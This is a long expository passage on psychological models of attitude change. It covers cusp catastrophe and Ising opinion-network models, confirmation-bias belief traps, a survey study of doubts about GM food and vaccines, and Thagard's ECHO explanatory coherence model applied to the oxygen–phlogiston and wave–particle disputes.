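Van der Maas, Kolstein and van der Pligt (2003), in *Sudden transitions in attitudes*, reanalysed these data and proposed a general method for testing such models. They turned each flag into a hypothesis about attitude change, then fitted cusp models with noise to the data. Large data sets on political attitudes supported a model in which information and involvement drive sudden changes, but the results suggested that involvement might be correlated with the attitude itself, and the researchers called for better measures of both inputs. In the model, involvement divides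 people without favouring either side. If involved people lean mostly one way, the questions about involvement may be partly measuring information.

A broader test, *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor* (2025), gave mixed results. Hoffstadt, Smal, van der Maas and colleagues analysed responses about general political orientation, the European Union and COVID-19 vaccines from five large representative surveys, which covered 79 countries over eight years. They also introduced a method for detecting multiple peaks that suits rating scales and very large samples.

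They found that more involved people held more extreme attitudes. On COVID-19 vaccines, the answers matched the predictions of the group's opinion model, which builds on the cusp. On political orientation and the EU, involvement either had no effect or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model. More extreme attitudes are weaker evidence for a cusp than two peaks in the distribution of attitudes would be, because a group can become more extreme while everyone moves to the same side.

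The cusp model therefore does not describe political attitudes in general. It may work better for attitudes to vaccines because vaccination is a single topic with a practical yes-or-no decision, whereas a person's place on the left–right scale sums up many attitudes. If those attitudes jump at different times, their sum can change smoothly. This explanation is untested, and a defender of the model could use similar reasoning to excuse almost any failure.

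### When involved people talk to each other

The cusp describes one person at a time, but people also change each other's minds. Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, developed the hierarchical Ising opinion model, a simulated social network in which each person's opinion follows its own cusp. In the version that van der Maas gives in his textbook, a person's opinion O changes at each step by

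(I + (A − 0.5)O − O³) × 0.01 + noise

Here, I is the person's information and A is their attention. The normal variable a is therefore I, and the splitting variable b is A − 0.5. Opinions change smoothly when attention is below 0.5 and can jump when it is above 0.5.

Conversations change both inputs. The probability that a person starts a conversation equals their attention. Each conversation raises the attention of both people, which otherwise slowly declines. Each person also moves towards the other's information:

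new I = r × own I + (1 − r) × other's I

The weight r measures stubbornness. In the simplest case it is 1/(1 + e^(−p(A − A′))), where A′ is the other person's attention and p is the strength of persuasion. The less attentive person therefore moves further.

For example, suppose p is 2 and an activist with information +0.3 and attention 1 talks to an opponent whose information is −0.3. If the opponent's attention is 0.2, r is 0.17 and the opponent's information moves to +0.20. The opponent's opinion then drifts to about +0.42, so the opponent now sides with the activist. If the opponent's attention is 0.9, r is 0.45 and the information moves only to +0.03. At that attention, the opinion jumps to positive only when the information passes +0.10, so it weakens from −0.86 to −0.59 but stays negative, even though the information now favours the activist. These figures leave out noise and the rise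 in attention from the conversation.

This underlies what van der Maas and colleagues call the persuasion paradox. In one simulation, they added a few highly attentive activists to a population that held the opposite opinion and paid little attention to the issue. The activists started most of the conversations and had more influence in them, so their opinion spread quickly at first. However, the conversations also made people care more. Some people became involved before they changed sides. They became firm opponents and started persuading others, and the population split into two camps. Activism can spread further if attention rises more slowly.

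In another simulation, high attention polarized the population, and the division remained after the underlying difference in information had disappeared. It ended only when attention also fell.

These results support the advice to give people information without raising their involvement, but people whose involvement is too low drift back to neutral after the conversation ends. The model therefore suggests informing people while their attention is low and raising it only after their opinion has changed.

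No experiment has yet shown that this works on people. *Unfreezing attitudes* proposes a study of one consequence. Asking people about their opinion makes them think about it, so a questionnaire just before a persuasive message could "freeze" the opinion and make the message less effective. The study would compare people who do and do not complete the questionnaire first. It would also include an early questionnaire, to see whether the involvement it creates fades, and delayed measurements, to see whether a questionnaire after the message helps preserve the change.

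The model's most unusual prediction concerns people who refuse to talk to anyone whose opinion differs too much from theirs. In a simulation with many uninvolved meat eaters and some involved vegetarians, this refusal increased polarization. The researchers then pushed some vegetarians into eating meat without changing their information. Because of hysteresis, these vegetarians kept eating meat for a while, so the meat eaters were willing to talk to them, and information in favour of vegetarianism spread. Van der Maas notes that this prediction, too, is untested.

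### Belief traps

A belief can also become stuck without a network of linked judgments. Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022), in *Belief traps*, explain rigid beliefs by confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence as supporting what one already believes. Their model has two curves. One shows how a belief strengthens as the perceived evidence for it grows. This curve is S-shaped, and is steeper for people who think in black and white than for people with more nuanced views. The other curve shows how the belief affects the way a person perceives evidence, so that neutral evidence looks favourable to a believer and unfavourable to a disbeliever.

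Belief and perceived evidence are in balance where the curves cross. If black-and-white thinking and confirmation bias are both strong enough, the curves cross three times, at stable belief, stable disbelief and an unstable neutral point between them. A small disturbance, such as a conversation with a sceptical friend, can end a belief that is near the point of collapse.

Scheffer and colleagues present the model only as a diagram, but it can be written as an equation. If the S-shaped curve is tanh with steepness s, and confirmation bias shifts the perceived evidence by c times the belief B, then

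B = tanh(s(cB + E))

where E is the objective evidence. This is the averaged attitude equation, with black-and-white thinking in place of attention and confirmation bias in place of the links. With s = 1 and c = 2, a firm belief survives until the evidence against it passes about 0.53, the same threshold as in the attitude network. Finding a cusp in survey answers therefore does not show whether linked judgments or confirmation bias produced it.

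The two explanations disagree about the effect of careful thought. In the attitude network, thinking more about an issue makes a jump harder to trigger. Scheffer and colleagues instead expect deliberate reasoning to counteract confirmation bias and black-and-white thinking, which would make beliefs easier to change. An experiment could test this by having people reflect on a disputed issue before they receive new evidence. It would need to separate dwelling on an opinion from checking it for bias, because the two may have opposite effects.

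The evidence for belief traps comes from separate studies of the feedback between belief and perception. In one type of experiment, people who had made a preliminary judgment about the average of a series of numbers gave less weight to later numbers, especially those that contradicted their judgment. People with a spider phobia also overestimate the size of spiders, which may reinforce their fear. These findings support the feedback, but they do not show that beliefs have two tipping points.

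Scheffer and colleagues also cite evidence that stress promotes black-and-white thinking. They suggest that reducing poverty and social stress may be the most effective way to prevent rigid beliefs, and mention a universal basic income as one possible measure. Their model gives little support for these policy suggestions, because it describes a single belief and has not been fitted to data on how people's beliefs change.

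### Objections to catastrophe models

Zeeman's 1976 article in *Scientific American* popularized catastrophe models in the behavioural and social sciences, with examples such as aggression in dogs. Zahler and Sussmann (1977) replied in *Nature* with ten criticisms. According to van der Maas, several concerned how researchers inferred a cusp from data. Zahler and Sussmann said that the models made no testable predictions and that there was no way to tell whether data fitted them.

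Van der Maas answers that the flags provide testable predictions and that Cobb's method measures how well the model fits. He also argues that the critics cannot consistently call the models both unfalsifiable and contradicted by data. The 2025 survey analysis supports his claim that the predictions are testable, because they failed for two of the three topics.

Researchers still have much freedom in choosing the inputs. The splitting variable, b, could be interest, importance or emotional value, and van der Maas treats it as whatever these have in common. If a test fails, supporters of the model can blame the way the survey measured involvement. Van der Maas concedes that psychological theories tend to be quickly modified when a result contradicts them. Deriving the model from the attitude network narrows the choice by tying b to attention and the strength of the links, but surveys rarely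 measure these separately.

Zahler and Sussmann also objected to treating separate categories of behaviour, such as attacking and not attacking, as points on a continuous scale. The same objection applies to being for or against something. The attitude network partly addresses this, because an intermediate attitude means that some of a person's judgments and feelings are favourable and others are not. In van der Maas's view, whether psychological scales measure real quantities is still one of the hardest questions in the field.

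Van der Maas himself also objects that in the cusp model, people who become highly involved always end up at one of the extremes or move between them. Yet a judge, for example, needs to pay close attention to a case and remain neutral. Van der Maas suggests a model in which each element can be −1, 0 or +1, with extra energy added for the two non-neutral states. This resembles the butterfly, a more complex catastrophe that can have a third stable attitude in the middle. The butterfly has four inputs instead of two, which would make it harder to test.

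Allowing graded answers does not by itself produce involved moderates. *Mean-field theory of the general-spin Ising model* examines elements with seven possible values, including neutral, but without the extra energy cost. At high attention there are still only two stable attitudes, though they lie closer to neutral and a smaller push switches between them. In simulations, hysteresis narrowed as the number of possible values increased, then levelled off.

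## Vaccines and modified food: predicting who changes their mind

The attitude network and the cusp model both describe change within one person, but most of the evidence for them comes from surveys that questioned each person once. A more direct test is to measure how inconsistent people's beliefs are, question them again later, and see whether those with the most inconsistent beliefs changed the most. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, did this with Americans who had doubts about genetically modified (GM) food or childhood vaccines.

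### Three waves of questions

The researchers screened 2,482 people from a national random sample and kept the 1,832 who rated GM food or childhood vaccines below the top of a seven-point safety scale. This loose definition of doubt included people who answered 6. The analysis covers the 979 people who completed every wave, 549 of whom answered about GM food and 430 about vaccines. Their median age was 60.

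Each questionnaire measured 20 beliefs. Twelve were moral, such as whether GM food is natural, whether it benefits children and whether God approves of it. The other eight were estimates of how many people in a group, such as doctors, journalists or the participant's family and close friends, think GM food is safe.

Participants answered a questionnaire once in wave 1, twice in wave 2 about 20 days later, and once in wave 3 about 10 days after that. Between the two wave 2 questionnaires, most read a short message saying that the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine had found no evidence of harm. Some versions added a social or moral point, for example that 88% of American scientists think GM food is safe to eat, or that farmers have modified crops for thousands of years. One group for each topic read no message.

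The messages had little effect. Acceptance rose on average in every group, including the one that read no message. It rose more with three of the five GM food messages than with no message, but none of the vaccine messages made a significant difference. About 62% of participants became more accepting on average and 38% more sceptical. Dalege and van der Does therefore tried to predict how much each person would change, regardless of direction.

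### Measuring a person's inconsistency

For each topic, the researchers estimated one network from all participants. They first removed each person's average from the data so that the links between beliefs would reflect changes over time and not lasting differences between people. Each link is a partial correlation, which shows how closely the answers to two questions vary together when the other 18 answers stay the same. The strongest link in the GM food network, 0.30, joined participants' estimates of what doctors think and what scientists think.

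The model fitted the data best when its links stayed the same across all four measurements and only β changed. Dalege and van der Does call β network interdependence and interpret it as attention. The group's beliefs therefore settled over this month without any detectable learning in the links.

A person's network dissonance is the sum, over all pairs of beliefs, of

link × |difference between the two answers|

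For example, suppose answers run from −1 to +1, the link between doctors and scientists is 0.3, and each of them has a link of 0.1 to the belief that GM food benefits children. A person who answers +1 for doctors and scientists but −1 for children scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. A person who answers +1 for doctors and children but −1 for scientists scores 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. Without weighting by the links, both would score 4, although the second person's answers conflict across a much stronger link.

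### How well inconsistency predicted change

People with higher dissonance before the message changed more. The correlation between dissonance and the size of the change in a person's average belief was 0.24 for change during wave 2 and 0.13 for change between waves 2 and 3. For single beliefs, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.19.

These effects are real but small. If both measures were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.24 would mean that 58% of the more inconsistent half of participants were in the half that changed more, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of 0.13 would mean 54%.

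Weighting by the links improved the prediction modestly. In a separate comparison, it raised the correlation during wave 2 from 0.16 to 0.22 for average change and from 0.20 to 0.27 for single beliefs. Over the following ten days the gain was only 0.02 in each case, and it was not significant for average change. Dalege and van der Does estimated the links from all four measurements, including the later answers they were trying to predict, so the advantage of weighting still needs a test on new data.

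Dissonance fell during wave 2 by 0.22 standard deviations for GM food and 0.43 for vaccines, then stayed level on average until wave 3. Interdependence had risen sharply between wave 1 and wave 2. The researchers propose that the questionnaires made people think about the topic, which led them to make their beliefs more consistent. However, they did not measure attention separately, and they could estimate interdependence only for the whole group.

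Careless answering could explain part of the pattern. People who answer hastily give inconsistent answers, and they give different answers the next time even if their beliefs haven't changed. Dissonance would then predict change even if beliefs had no effect on one another. Dissonance predicted change in average belief during wave 2 equally well for people who read a message and people who read none, which fits both explanations.

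### Two weak points: feelings and direction

In the model, inconsistency changes beliefs because people feel it. The study asked participants how at ease, unbothered and comfortable they felt, and these answers should have tracked their calculated dissonance. The correlations ranged from only 0.06 to 0.20, and two of the three for genetically modified food were not significant. Dalege and van der Does attribute the weak correlations to the questions, which seem to have measured dislike of the topic. People with more negative beliefs reported more discomfort, with correlations of about −0.45 between beliefs and discomfort.

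The preprint *Using a Cognitive Network Model of Moral and Social Beliefs* (Dalege and van der Does, 2021) found that calculated and felt dissonance were related only among people whose beliefs were neutral or positive. Its proposed explanation was that sceptics felt uneasy about disagreeing with the scientists they knew were running the study. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

The model also doesn't predict which way a person will change. In an exploratory analysis, people with high dissonance about GM food became more positive if they started out positive and more negative if they started out negative. Among neutral people, dissonance predicted no significant movement either way. For vaccines, the pattern was clear only among people who started out negative, a group of only 43.

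In the energy landscape, these people moved, on average, deeper into the valley they were already in, away from the hill they would have to cross to convert to the beliefs in the other valley.

### Why the study could not find a jump

The statistical method described the answers with a normal distribution, which has a single peak, so it could not represent two stable states. A network with two attractors should produce two peaks when attention is high. The researchers checked their data and found that they fitted a normal distribution. This counts against jumps in this sample, although the screening had already removed the people most convinced of safety, who might have formed part of a second peak.

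How the study calculated dissonance also matters. The preprint multiplied the two answers, as the attitude network does, while the published study used the distance between them. The table compares the energies the two methods give for three beliefs that support one another with links of weight 1.

| Answers | Energy from distances | Energy from products |
|---|---|---|
| all three at +1 | 0 | −3 |
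| all three neutral (0) | 0 | 0 |
| two at +1, one at −1 | 4 | +1 |

When energy is calculated from distances, a person who is neutral about everything is as consistent as one who strongly favours everything. Products give firm agreement lower energy than neutrality, which creates two separate valleys. In later simulations, Dalege and two other researchers compared six ways of calculating the energy, and only products made beliefs split increasingly into two camps as attention rose.

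The published study therefore tested a version of the model that is not expected to jump. The preprint tested the version that can jump and found weaker correlations with change, 0.12 for GM food and 0.16 for vaccines. These are not directly comparable with the published correlations because the preprint counted only changes in moral beliefs and left out people who read no message.

### Personal, social and external dissonance

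The 20 beliefs in the study mix people's own views with their views of what others think. *Networks of Beliefs* (Dalege, Galesic and Olsson, 2024) separates the two and distinguishes three kinds of dissonance. A woman who believes that vaccines work but are dangerous has personal dissonance. If she trusts vaccines and thinks that her friend does not, she has social dissonance. If the friend in fact trusts vaccines, she is wrong about him, which is external dissonance. She can feel this last kind only if something reveals the mistake, such as seeing him get vaccinated.

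In each case, the theory separates potential dissonance, which is the inconsistency itself, from felt dissonance, which is the discomfort of noticing it. Attention turns one into the other, and each kind of dissonance has its own level of attention, β. The felt dissonance that acts on a person's own beliefs is

D = β(personal) × H(personal) + β(social) × H(social)

where each H is an energy calculated from products. A similar formula, with social and external terms, governs what the person thinks others believe. A friend's actual opinion therefore never acts on the person directly. It first has to change the person's idea of what the friend thinks.

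Whether a person favours or opposes vaccination can depend on how much attention they pay to their own beliefs (personal attention) and to what they think others believe (social attention). In the simulations, links between a person's own beliefs have a strength of 0.4, and links between their own beliefs and the beliefs they perceive in others have a strength of 1. Suppose nine of a person's beliefs favour vaccination and the person thinks that four friends oppose it. The nine beliefs contribute 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 in favour, and the friends contribute 4 against. With both kinds of attention at 1, the total is 3.6 − 4 = −0.4, which is slightly against. If personal attention is 2 and social attention is 0.5, the total is 7.2 − 2 = 5.2, which is in favour. If personal attention is 0.5 and social attention is 2, it is 1.8 − 8 = −6.2, which is against.

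Very high attention can also trap a network in one pattern of beliefs even if a more consistent overall pattern exists. Each belief then fits its neighbours so closely that none will change until attention falls somewhat. This agrees with the advice, based on the cusp model, to persuade people while their attention is low.

### The two surveys behind the theory

The theory's main evidence comes from two surveys that Dalege and colleagues did not preregister. In May 2022 they used Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to ask 973 Americans about GM food and what five of their contacts thought of it. Later that year they questioned 669 members of a national panel about GM food, flu vaccination and climate change. Each panel member named a friend, whom the researchers then questioned directly.

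The questions about felt dissonance in the Mechanical Turk survey worked better than those in the 2022 study. People's potential personal dissonance was associated with the conflict they felt among their own beliefs (a standardized coefficient of 0.42) and hardly at all with the conflict they felt with their contacts (0.05). Potential social dissonance was associated more strongly with felt conflict with contacts (0.55) than with felt conflict among their own beliefs (0.12).

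The panel survey gave weaker results. The coefficient was only 0.07 for social dissonance and a nonsignificant 0.03 for external dissonance. The evidence that people feel external dissonance is therefore poor, although the survey measured each kind of felt dissonance with just one question per topic.

To measure attention, Dalege and colleagues asked participants how important it was to them that their beliefs agree with each other, that their beliefs agree with those of their contacts, and that they know what their contacts think. The answers formed three separate but overlapping factors. The statistical model fitted well only after the researchers allowed for similarly worded questions. As the theory predicts, people who cared more about consistency had less potential dissonance, with coefficients of −0.21 for personal and −0.17 for social dissonance.

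The theory's central claim is that inconsistency and attention have to occur together to change a belief. A direct test would check whether people who are both inconsistent and attentive change more than people who are only one or the other. The results from the two surveys mostly concern inconsistency and attention separately. In the Mechanical Turk survey, people who cared more about consistency changed less after reading a message about GM food. The theory can explain this, because attentive people have usually made their beliefs consistent already, but so can the simpler view that some people hold firm opinions.

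The same survey gives the closest thing to evidence of two stable states. Average beliefs about GM food split more clearly into two peaks among people who cared a lot about consistency, and were closer to a single peak among the others. The cusp predicts this divergence, but as with the older data on strength of feeling, people's views may have shaped their answers about how much they care about consistency. The survey did not follow anyone from one peak to the other.

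Simulations extend the theory to whole groups. One simulation had two groups of 15 people who leaned slightly in opposite directions, and everyone's attention gradually rose. The groups always ended up at opposite extremes when they had few or no contacts with each other, and at the same extreme when there were as many contacts between groups as within them. The groups became extreme without any new information, but real groups may differ in more ways than attention and contact.

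### Links between people and links within a person

The most serious objection to this research is that the links between beliefs may not exist in any one person's mind. Suppose half of a population usually answers 6 to two questions and the other half usually answers 2, and everyone's answers vary by one point from week to week, independently for each question. The correlation between the two questions would be 0.8 in a single survey, but zero within each person over time, and changing one belief would not change the other.

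Brandt and Morgan (2022), in *Between-Person Methods Provide Limited Insight About Within-Person Belief Systems*, note that a single survey mixes differences between people with changes within each person, and nobody can separate them afterwards. They examined the problem with surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly in the Netherlands and the United States. *Towards a Unified Framework* (2014) lists common reasons why between-person and within-person patterns differ, including subgroups like the two halves above and trends over time that affect several answers at once.

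The objection applies fully to the election surveys that linked dense networks to strong attitudes. Dalege and van der Does partly answer it in their own study. When they separated changes within people from differences between them, the average correlation between beliefs fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for GM food and from 0.41 to 0.28 for vaccines. But the pairs of beliefs ranked almost the same by strength of correlation before and after the separation (r = 0.98 and 0.97).

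This shows that much of the apparent strength of the links came from differences between people, though the overall pattern held within people on average. If trusting scientists made half the participants more favourable to GM food and the other half less so, the average link would be near zero and wouldn't describe any of them. Four measurements per person are too few to estimate 190 links for each, and Dalege and van der Does suggest individual networks as a next step.

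One alternative is to ask people how their beliefs are related. Mark Brandt's conceptual similarity task measures one person's belief system at a time, and *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (2024) uses it to study how belief systems are structured and how attitudes change. In *How we connect our political beliefs*, an introduction to an interview with Brandt, Grossmann says that beliefs that go together in society need not fit together in people's own heads, and that the links people see themselves better predict how their opinions change. However, people can think two beliefs are related without changing one when the other changes.

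Experiments avoid that problem by changing one attitude and measuring the others. In *Belief system networks can be used to predict*, Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt ran two such experiments with about 3,000 Americans each. They estimated a network from the participants' initial answers and preregistered which other attitudes should change and by how much. They conclude that the network is useful for predicting where change will spread. Since they estimated it from the whole sample, their work suggests that group-level links can help predict average effects, even if those links are wrong about many individuals.

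A methodological article in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science* supports this reading. It argues that repeated measurements of the same people are very helpful for establishing a cause, but neither necessary nor sufficient. An experiment that compares different people can show an average effect without them, and two beliefs can rise and fall together within one person because something else affects both.

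*Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (Brandt and Sleegers, 2021) treats each person's political attitudes and identities as a causal network that outside events also affect. Simulations of this kind can reproduce known facts. For example, work presented at Stockholm University's cultural evolution seminar found that dense networks produce ideologues, people with consistent and stable beliefs. But such a match is a weak test of a theory, since a model with confirmation bias and no network also produces stable beliefs.

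Differences between individuals' belief networks can affect whether a society polarizes. In *From cognitive coherence to political polarization*, Batzke, Steiglechner and colleagues gave simulated people different belief systems based on European survey data. These people's opinions polarized when they tried hard to keep their beliefs consistent, and especially when their belief systems had different structures. Averaging the networks would have hidden the effect of these structural differences.

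The average is even less useful for predicting a jump. In the example of three beliefs about a colleague, the threshold is twice the strength of the links. If one person's links have a strength of 0.5 and another's 1.5, their thresholds are 1 and 3, while the average network has a threshold of 2. A push of 1.5 would flip all three of the first person's beliefs, but the forecast from the average network would be that neither person changes.

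## Oxygen against phlogiston: the explanatory coherence model

Researchers who study belief networks through surveys have to infer the links from correlations. In a scientific dispute the links are easier to find, because scientists write down which claims explain which facts and which claims contradict each other. In *Explanatory coherence*, the philosopher Paul Thagard (1989) built networks from such arguments. He presented a theory of how people choose between rival explanations and a computer program, ECHO, that applies it. One of his main examples is the dispute over burning. For much of the eighteenth century, most chemists thought that burning bodies give off phlogiston. Antoine Lavoisier argued that they combine with oxygen from the air, and within a generation most chemists agreed with him.

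### Seven principles

The theory starts from pairs of propositions, which can cohere (hold together) or incohere (resist holding together). Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the principles in their later form:

| Principle | Content |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | If P coheres with Q, then Q coheres with P. The same goes for incoherence. |
| Explanation | A hypothesis coheres with what it explains, and hypotheses that explain something together cohere with each other. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker these links are. |
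| Analogy | Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere. |
| Data priority | Reports of observations have some acceptability of their own. |
| Contradiction | Contradictory propositions incohere. |
| Competition | Two hypotheses that explain the same fact incohere, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together. |
| Acceptability | Whether to accept a proposition depends on how well it coheres with all the others. A hypothesis loses acceptability if it explains only a few of the relevant results. |

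The 1989 version had no principle of competition. Its seventh principle, which Thagard later dropped, concerned the coherence of the whole system. He added the principle of competition because scientists treat some hypotheses as rivals even when both could be true. For example, a meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed to the extinction of the dinosaurs, but scientists generally argue for one against the other.

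In ECHO, explanation has to mean more than logical implication. If general relativity implies the motion of the planets, so does general relativity combined with today's baseball scores. If implication counted as explanation, the scores would gain support from astronomy. ECHO cannot distinguish a real explanation from an empty one, so the person who prepares the input decides what explains what.

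### From principles to a network

Each proposition is a unit in the network, with an activation between −1 (fully rejected) and 1 (fully accepted). If hypotheses H1 and H2 together explain observation E1, ECHO creates three positive links: H1–E1, H2–E1 and H1–H2. It creates negative links between propositions that contradict or compete with each other. ECHO gives priority to data through a special unit that always has an activation of 1 and a positive link to every observation.

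Thagard's default strengths are 0.04 for positive links and −0.06 for negative ones. When an explanation needs two hypotheses, its positive links drop to 0.02. All other units typically start at 0. In each cycle, ECHO adds up the input to every unit,

net = Σ (link × activation of the unit at its other end)

and then updates all activations at once:

new a = a(1 − d) + net × (1 − a), if net is positive

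new a = a(1 − d) + net × (a + 1), if net is negative

Here a is the unit's activation and d is a decay rate of 0.05, which pulls every activation towards 0. A unit stops changing when these terms balance, at

a = net / (|net| + d)

A net input of 0.05 therefore gives an activation of 0.5, and a net input of 0.45 gives 0.9. Unlike the attitude network, ECHO has no noise, so the same input always produces the same result.

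Such a network may not settle, because activation can circulate and make the units oscillate. Thagard ran most of his major examples 1,000 times each, varying excitation, inhibition and decay between 0.01 and 0.1. ECHO performed well as long as the positive links were weak relative to the negative ones.

### Lavoisier's argument

Thagard took the oxygen example from Lavoisier's 1783 attack on the phlogiston theory. It has eight observations, and each theory has six hypotheses. The oxygen hypotheses are that pure air contains oxygen, that it contains the matter of heat, that burning bodies combine with oxygen, that oxygen has weight, that metals take up oxygen when they turn into calx (the powdery product of heating a metal in air), and that a calx releases oxygen when it turns back into metal. The phlogiston hypotheses are that combustible bodies contain phlogiston, that they contain the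 matter of heat, that burning releases phlogiston, that phlogiston can pass between bodies, that metals contain it, and that metals release it when they turn into calx.

The table shows how many hypotheses each side needs to explain each observation.

| Observation | Oxygen | Phlogiston |
|---|---|---|
| Burning gives off heat and light | 3 | 3 |
| One burning body can set fire to another | not explained | 3 |
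| Burning needs pure air | 2 | not explained |
| A burned body gains exactly the weight of the air it absorbs | 3 | not explained |
| Metals turn into calx | 2 | 2 |
| Metals gain weight when they do | 3 | not explained |
| The volume of air shrinks when they do | 2 | not explained |
| A calx gives off bubbles when it turns back into metal | 2 | not explained |

Only two pairs of hypotheses contradict each other directly. One pair is about whether burning bodies take up oxygen or release phlogiston, and the other is about the same question for metals that turn into calx. In each pair, the oxygen hypothesis helps to explain more observations, three against two for burning and three against one for calx. ECHO accepts the oxygen hypotheses and rejects the phlogiston ones.

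The rejection spreads from the two contradictions through the positive links. The claim that burning releases phlogiston shares explanations with three other claims: that combustible bodies contain phlogiston, that they contain the matter of heat, and that phlogiston can pass between bodies. Once its activation turns negative, it lowers the activations of these three too. Thagard gives this as a reason for letting activations fall below zero, because whole theories are then accepted or rejected together, as they usually are in the history of science. The principle of competition would increase the number of negative links in this example from two to 13, because every oxygen hypothesis would oppose every phlogiston hypothesis that explains the same observation.

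The result depends heavily on which observations are included. Lavoisier chose these to make his case, and a defender of phlogiston would have chosen others. Some defenders also explained the gain in weight by suggesting that phlogiston had negative weight. The simulation therefore shows that Lavoisier's argument is coherent on its own terms, but not that a neutral chemist in 1783 should have accepted it.

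### Waves and particles of light

A later example gives more detailed numbers. In *Waves, Particles, and Explanatory Coherence*, Eliasmith and Thagard (1997) modelled the nineteenth-century shift from Isaac Newton's particle theory of light to the wave theory. They took their input from a table published in 1833 by Baden Powell, who supported the wave theory but thought he had given the particle theory every advantage.

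The wave theory explains 21 of the 23 observations, and only one of these explanations needs a second hypothesis. The particle theory explains 11, four of them with an extra hypothesis, and it also wrongly predicts that the mass and shape of a slit affect how light spreads. ECHO gave the main wave hypothesis an activation of 0.94 and the main particle hypothesis −0.85. The four extra particle hypotheses ended with activations between −0.57 and −0.66.

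One of these is Newton's theory of fits, which held that light particles alternate between being easily reflected and easily transmitted. It helps to explain only one observation, the colours of thin plates such as soap films. With the default strengths, that observation settles at about 0.5. The theory of fits receives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 from the observation, 0.02 × (−0.85) = −0.017 from the main particle hypothesis, and −0.06 × 0.94 = −0.056 from the competing wave hypothesis. The net input is about −0.063, which gives an activation of −0.56, close to the published −0.57. Most of the negative input comes from the wave hypothesis, which explains the same colours without the theory of fits.

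Powell rated each explanation as perfect, imperfect or missing. The input to ECHO does not distinguish perfect from imperfect explanations, so both theories' imperfect explanations of dispersion (the splitting of light into colours) count fully.

Thagard also applied ECHO to Darwin's argument for evolution against creationism, where the principle of analogy matters because Darwin compared natural selection with the work of animal breeders. He applied it to legal reasoning in murder trials as well. Later experiments on jurors' judgments, covered in the section on a court case, tested whether people's opinions shift as such models predict.

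### Coherence as constraint satisfaction

ECHO is one way to solve a more general problem, defined mathematically in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997). A positive constraint links each pair of elements that cohere, and a negative constraint links each pair that incohere. The elements are then divided into accepted and rejected ones. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it accepts both elements or rejects both, and a negative constraint if it accepts exactly one. The task is to find the division with the highest coherence, W, which is the total weight of the constraints it satisfies.

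This is the energy of the attitude network turned upside down. If accepted elements have the state +1 and rejected ones −1, and there is no separate push from outside, then

E = (total weight of all constraints) − 2W

so the most coherent division is also the pattern with the lowest energy.

The principle of data priority repairs a weakness in the definition. Suppose two hypotheses contradict each other, and the first explains two facts while the second explains only one of them. Accepting the first hypothesis and both facts satisfies three of the four constraints. Accepting only the second hypothesis and the fact it explains also satisfies three. Exchanging all the accepted and rejected elements never changes W, so coherence alone cannot distinguish a view of the world from its exact opposite. If both facts must stay accepted, the second hypothesis satisfies only two constraints, while the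 first still satisfies three. Thagard and Verbeurgt use a similar argument to answer the objection that a coherent system of beliefs may have nothing to do with reality. Observations depend partly on the world, so a theory that gives them priority requires more than internal consistency.

Finding the best division is hard in general. Trying every division works for small problems, but 100 elements allow 2¹⁰⁰ divisions, more than 10³⁰. Thagard and Verbeurgt showed that the problem is at least as hard as MAX CUT, the problem of splitting the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A coherence problem with only negative constraints of equal weight is exactly MAX CUT. Nobody has found a fast exact method for MAX CUT or the large class of problems it belongs to, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

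An approximate method that Goemans and Williamson developed for MAX CUT guarantees an expected result of at least 0.878 times the best possible value, and Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the guarantee also holds for coherence. ECHO's kind of network has no such guarantee and can stop at a local maximum, a result better than its neighbours but not the best overall. On the examples Thagard and Verbeurgt tried, however, the two methods differed only in how they handled ties, and every ECHO network settled in fewer than 200 cycles.

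The definition covers only pairs of elements, so it can't represent three claims that are inconsistent together but compatible in pairs. In *A fuzzy measure for explanatory coherence*, Schoch (2000) similarly objects that ECHO does not adequately represent explanations linking more than two propositions. The paper proposes an alternative based on fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true.

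### Two theories and a handful of observations

A small example shows how a few new facts can overturn a whole theory. An old theory and a new one contradict each other, and each has two auxiliary claims that cohere with it. The contradiction has a weight of 5, and every other constraint has a weight of 1. The observations are always accepted. The old theory explains four observations and the new theory explains three.

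Accepting the old theory with its auxiliary claims satisfies the contradiction (5), the links between the old theory and its auxiliaries (2), the links between the new theory and its auxiliaries (2, because all three are rejected), and the old theory's links to its observations (4), for a total of 13. Accepting the new theory gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 12, so the old theory wins.

Then scientists make two more observations that only the new theory explains. The new theory's total rises to 14, while the old theory's stays at 13. In the best division, the new theory and its two auxiliary claims are now accepted and the old theory and its two are rejected. All six claims change status together, although the new observations directly support only one of them.

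If the contradiction had a weight of 3 instead of 5, accepting both theories would now satisfy constraints worth 13, more than the 12 for accepting the new theory alone. ECHO's negative links have to be stronger than its positive ones to prevent this.

### A switch of winner or a history-dependent jump?

The winning theory in the example changes at a sharp point, but this alone does not make the system bistable. ECHO normally starts each run from the same neutral activations, whatever it accepted in the previous run, so a fresh run without the two new observations would return to the old theory. As Thagard uses it, ECHO therefore shows no hysteresis.

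The network can have more than one stable pattern. One way to find them is to start from the accepted theory and change one claim at a time, making only changes that increase coherence. Thagard and Verbeurgt describe a similar procedure that starts from a random division. The table shows the results for the example, starting from the old theory, as the new theory explains more and more observations while the old one still explains four.

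| Observations that the new theory explains | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of the old theory alone | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Coherence of the new theory alone | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Result of changing one claim at a time | old | old | old | old | both |

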